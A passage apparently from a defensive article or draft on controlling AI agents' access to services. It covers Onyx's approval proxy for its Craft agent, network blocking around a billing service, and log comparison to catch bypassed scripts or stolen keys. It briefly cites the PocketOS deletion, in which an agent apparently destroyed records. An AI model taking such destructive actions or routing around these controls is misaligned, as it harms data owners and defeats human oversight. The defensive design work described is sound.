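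Products are beginning to combine these methods too. Onyx describes a proxy for its Craft agent with a rule for each action that always allows it, denies it or asks a person. If a person must approve an action, such as deleting a record, the proxy waits for the answer before attaching the key. This gives much more control than matching keys to domains, and it might have stopped the PocketOS deletion if someone had made deletions require approval and read the prompt. It doesn't by itself limit how many permitted actions an agent can take.

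Whatever the mixture, the network should block the agent from reaching the billing service except through the intended route. Hartman draws this lesson from older products that control employees' use of cloud services, where relying on programs to send their traffic through a checkpoint worked less well than blocking every other path. The draft also recommends comparing the billing service's log with the broker's records. If the log shows a credit with no matching script request, someone has bypassed the script or taken its key.
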